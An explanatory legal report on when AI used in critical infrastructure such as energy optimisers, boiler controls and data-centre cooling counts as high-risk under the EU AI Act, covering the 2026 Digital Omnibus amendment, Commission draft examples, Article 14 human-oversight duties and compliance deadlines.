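In the European Union, legal duties depend mainly on what a system is for and what happens if it fails. The AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. One entry covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

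The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this definition more precise when it amended the Act in July 2026. A safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for aspects unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the amending law's preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose, but the failure test still applies to a product the provider calls an optimiser.

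McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that this category applies only if the organisation using the system has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one site and not at another.

Software that suggests condenser-water temperatures will probably fall outside the class if independent trips protect the plant, because its failure would mostly waste energy. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts an industrial energy optimiser with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. Boiler software is harder to classify. It might qualify, even though its purpose is to save fuel, if a bad air setting could let hot gas escape from the furnace before other protection acted. For liquid cooling, Phaidra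 describes processors that slow down to prevent damage when they overheat. A failure there seems more likely to slow computing than to injure anyone, though an owner would have to confirm this for the whole site.

In the European Commission's draft examples, having a person between the software and the equipment does not determine whether a system is high-risk. One example places a system that warns grid operators of possible outages outside the high-risk class, partly because it only adds to the operators' options and is not essential for safe operation. The Commission reasons that a false warning creates no outage, but the example omits the possibility that an operator will respond to one by switching loads unnecessarily. Another example classes anomaly-detection software as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, even though people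 make those decisions.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a person to carry out or approve every action, so a system that controls the process directly could comply if it has a capable supervisor and a working stop function. An operator who copies thousands of values without understanding them might not provide effective oversight.

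According to DLA Piper, the amendment also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products covered by EU product laws to 2 August 2028. Machinery will follow its own regulation, to which the Commission can add requirements for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives August 2028 as the starting date for the explicit exclusion of performance optimisation. If that is right, owners of energy optimisers would have to rely on the general definition for the first eight months of the Annex III duties.

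McCann FitzGerald adds that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could affect plants that hand over control in stages. If a plant installs a high-risk advisory system in 2027 and connects it directly to the equipment in 2029, its owner will have to consider whether that connection is a significant design change.
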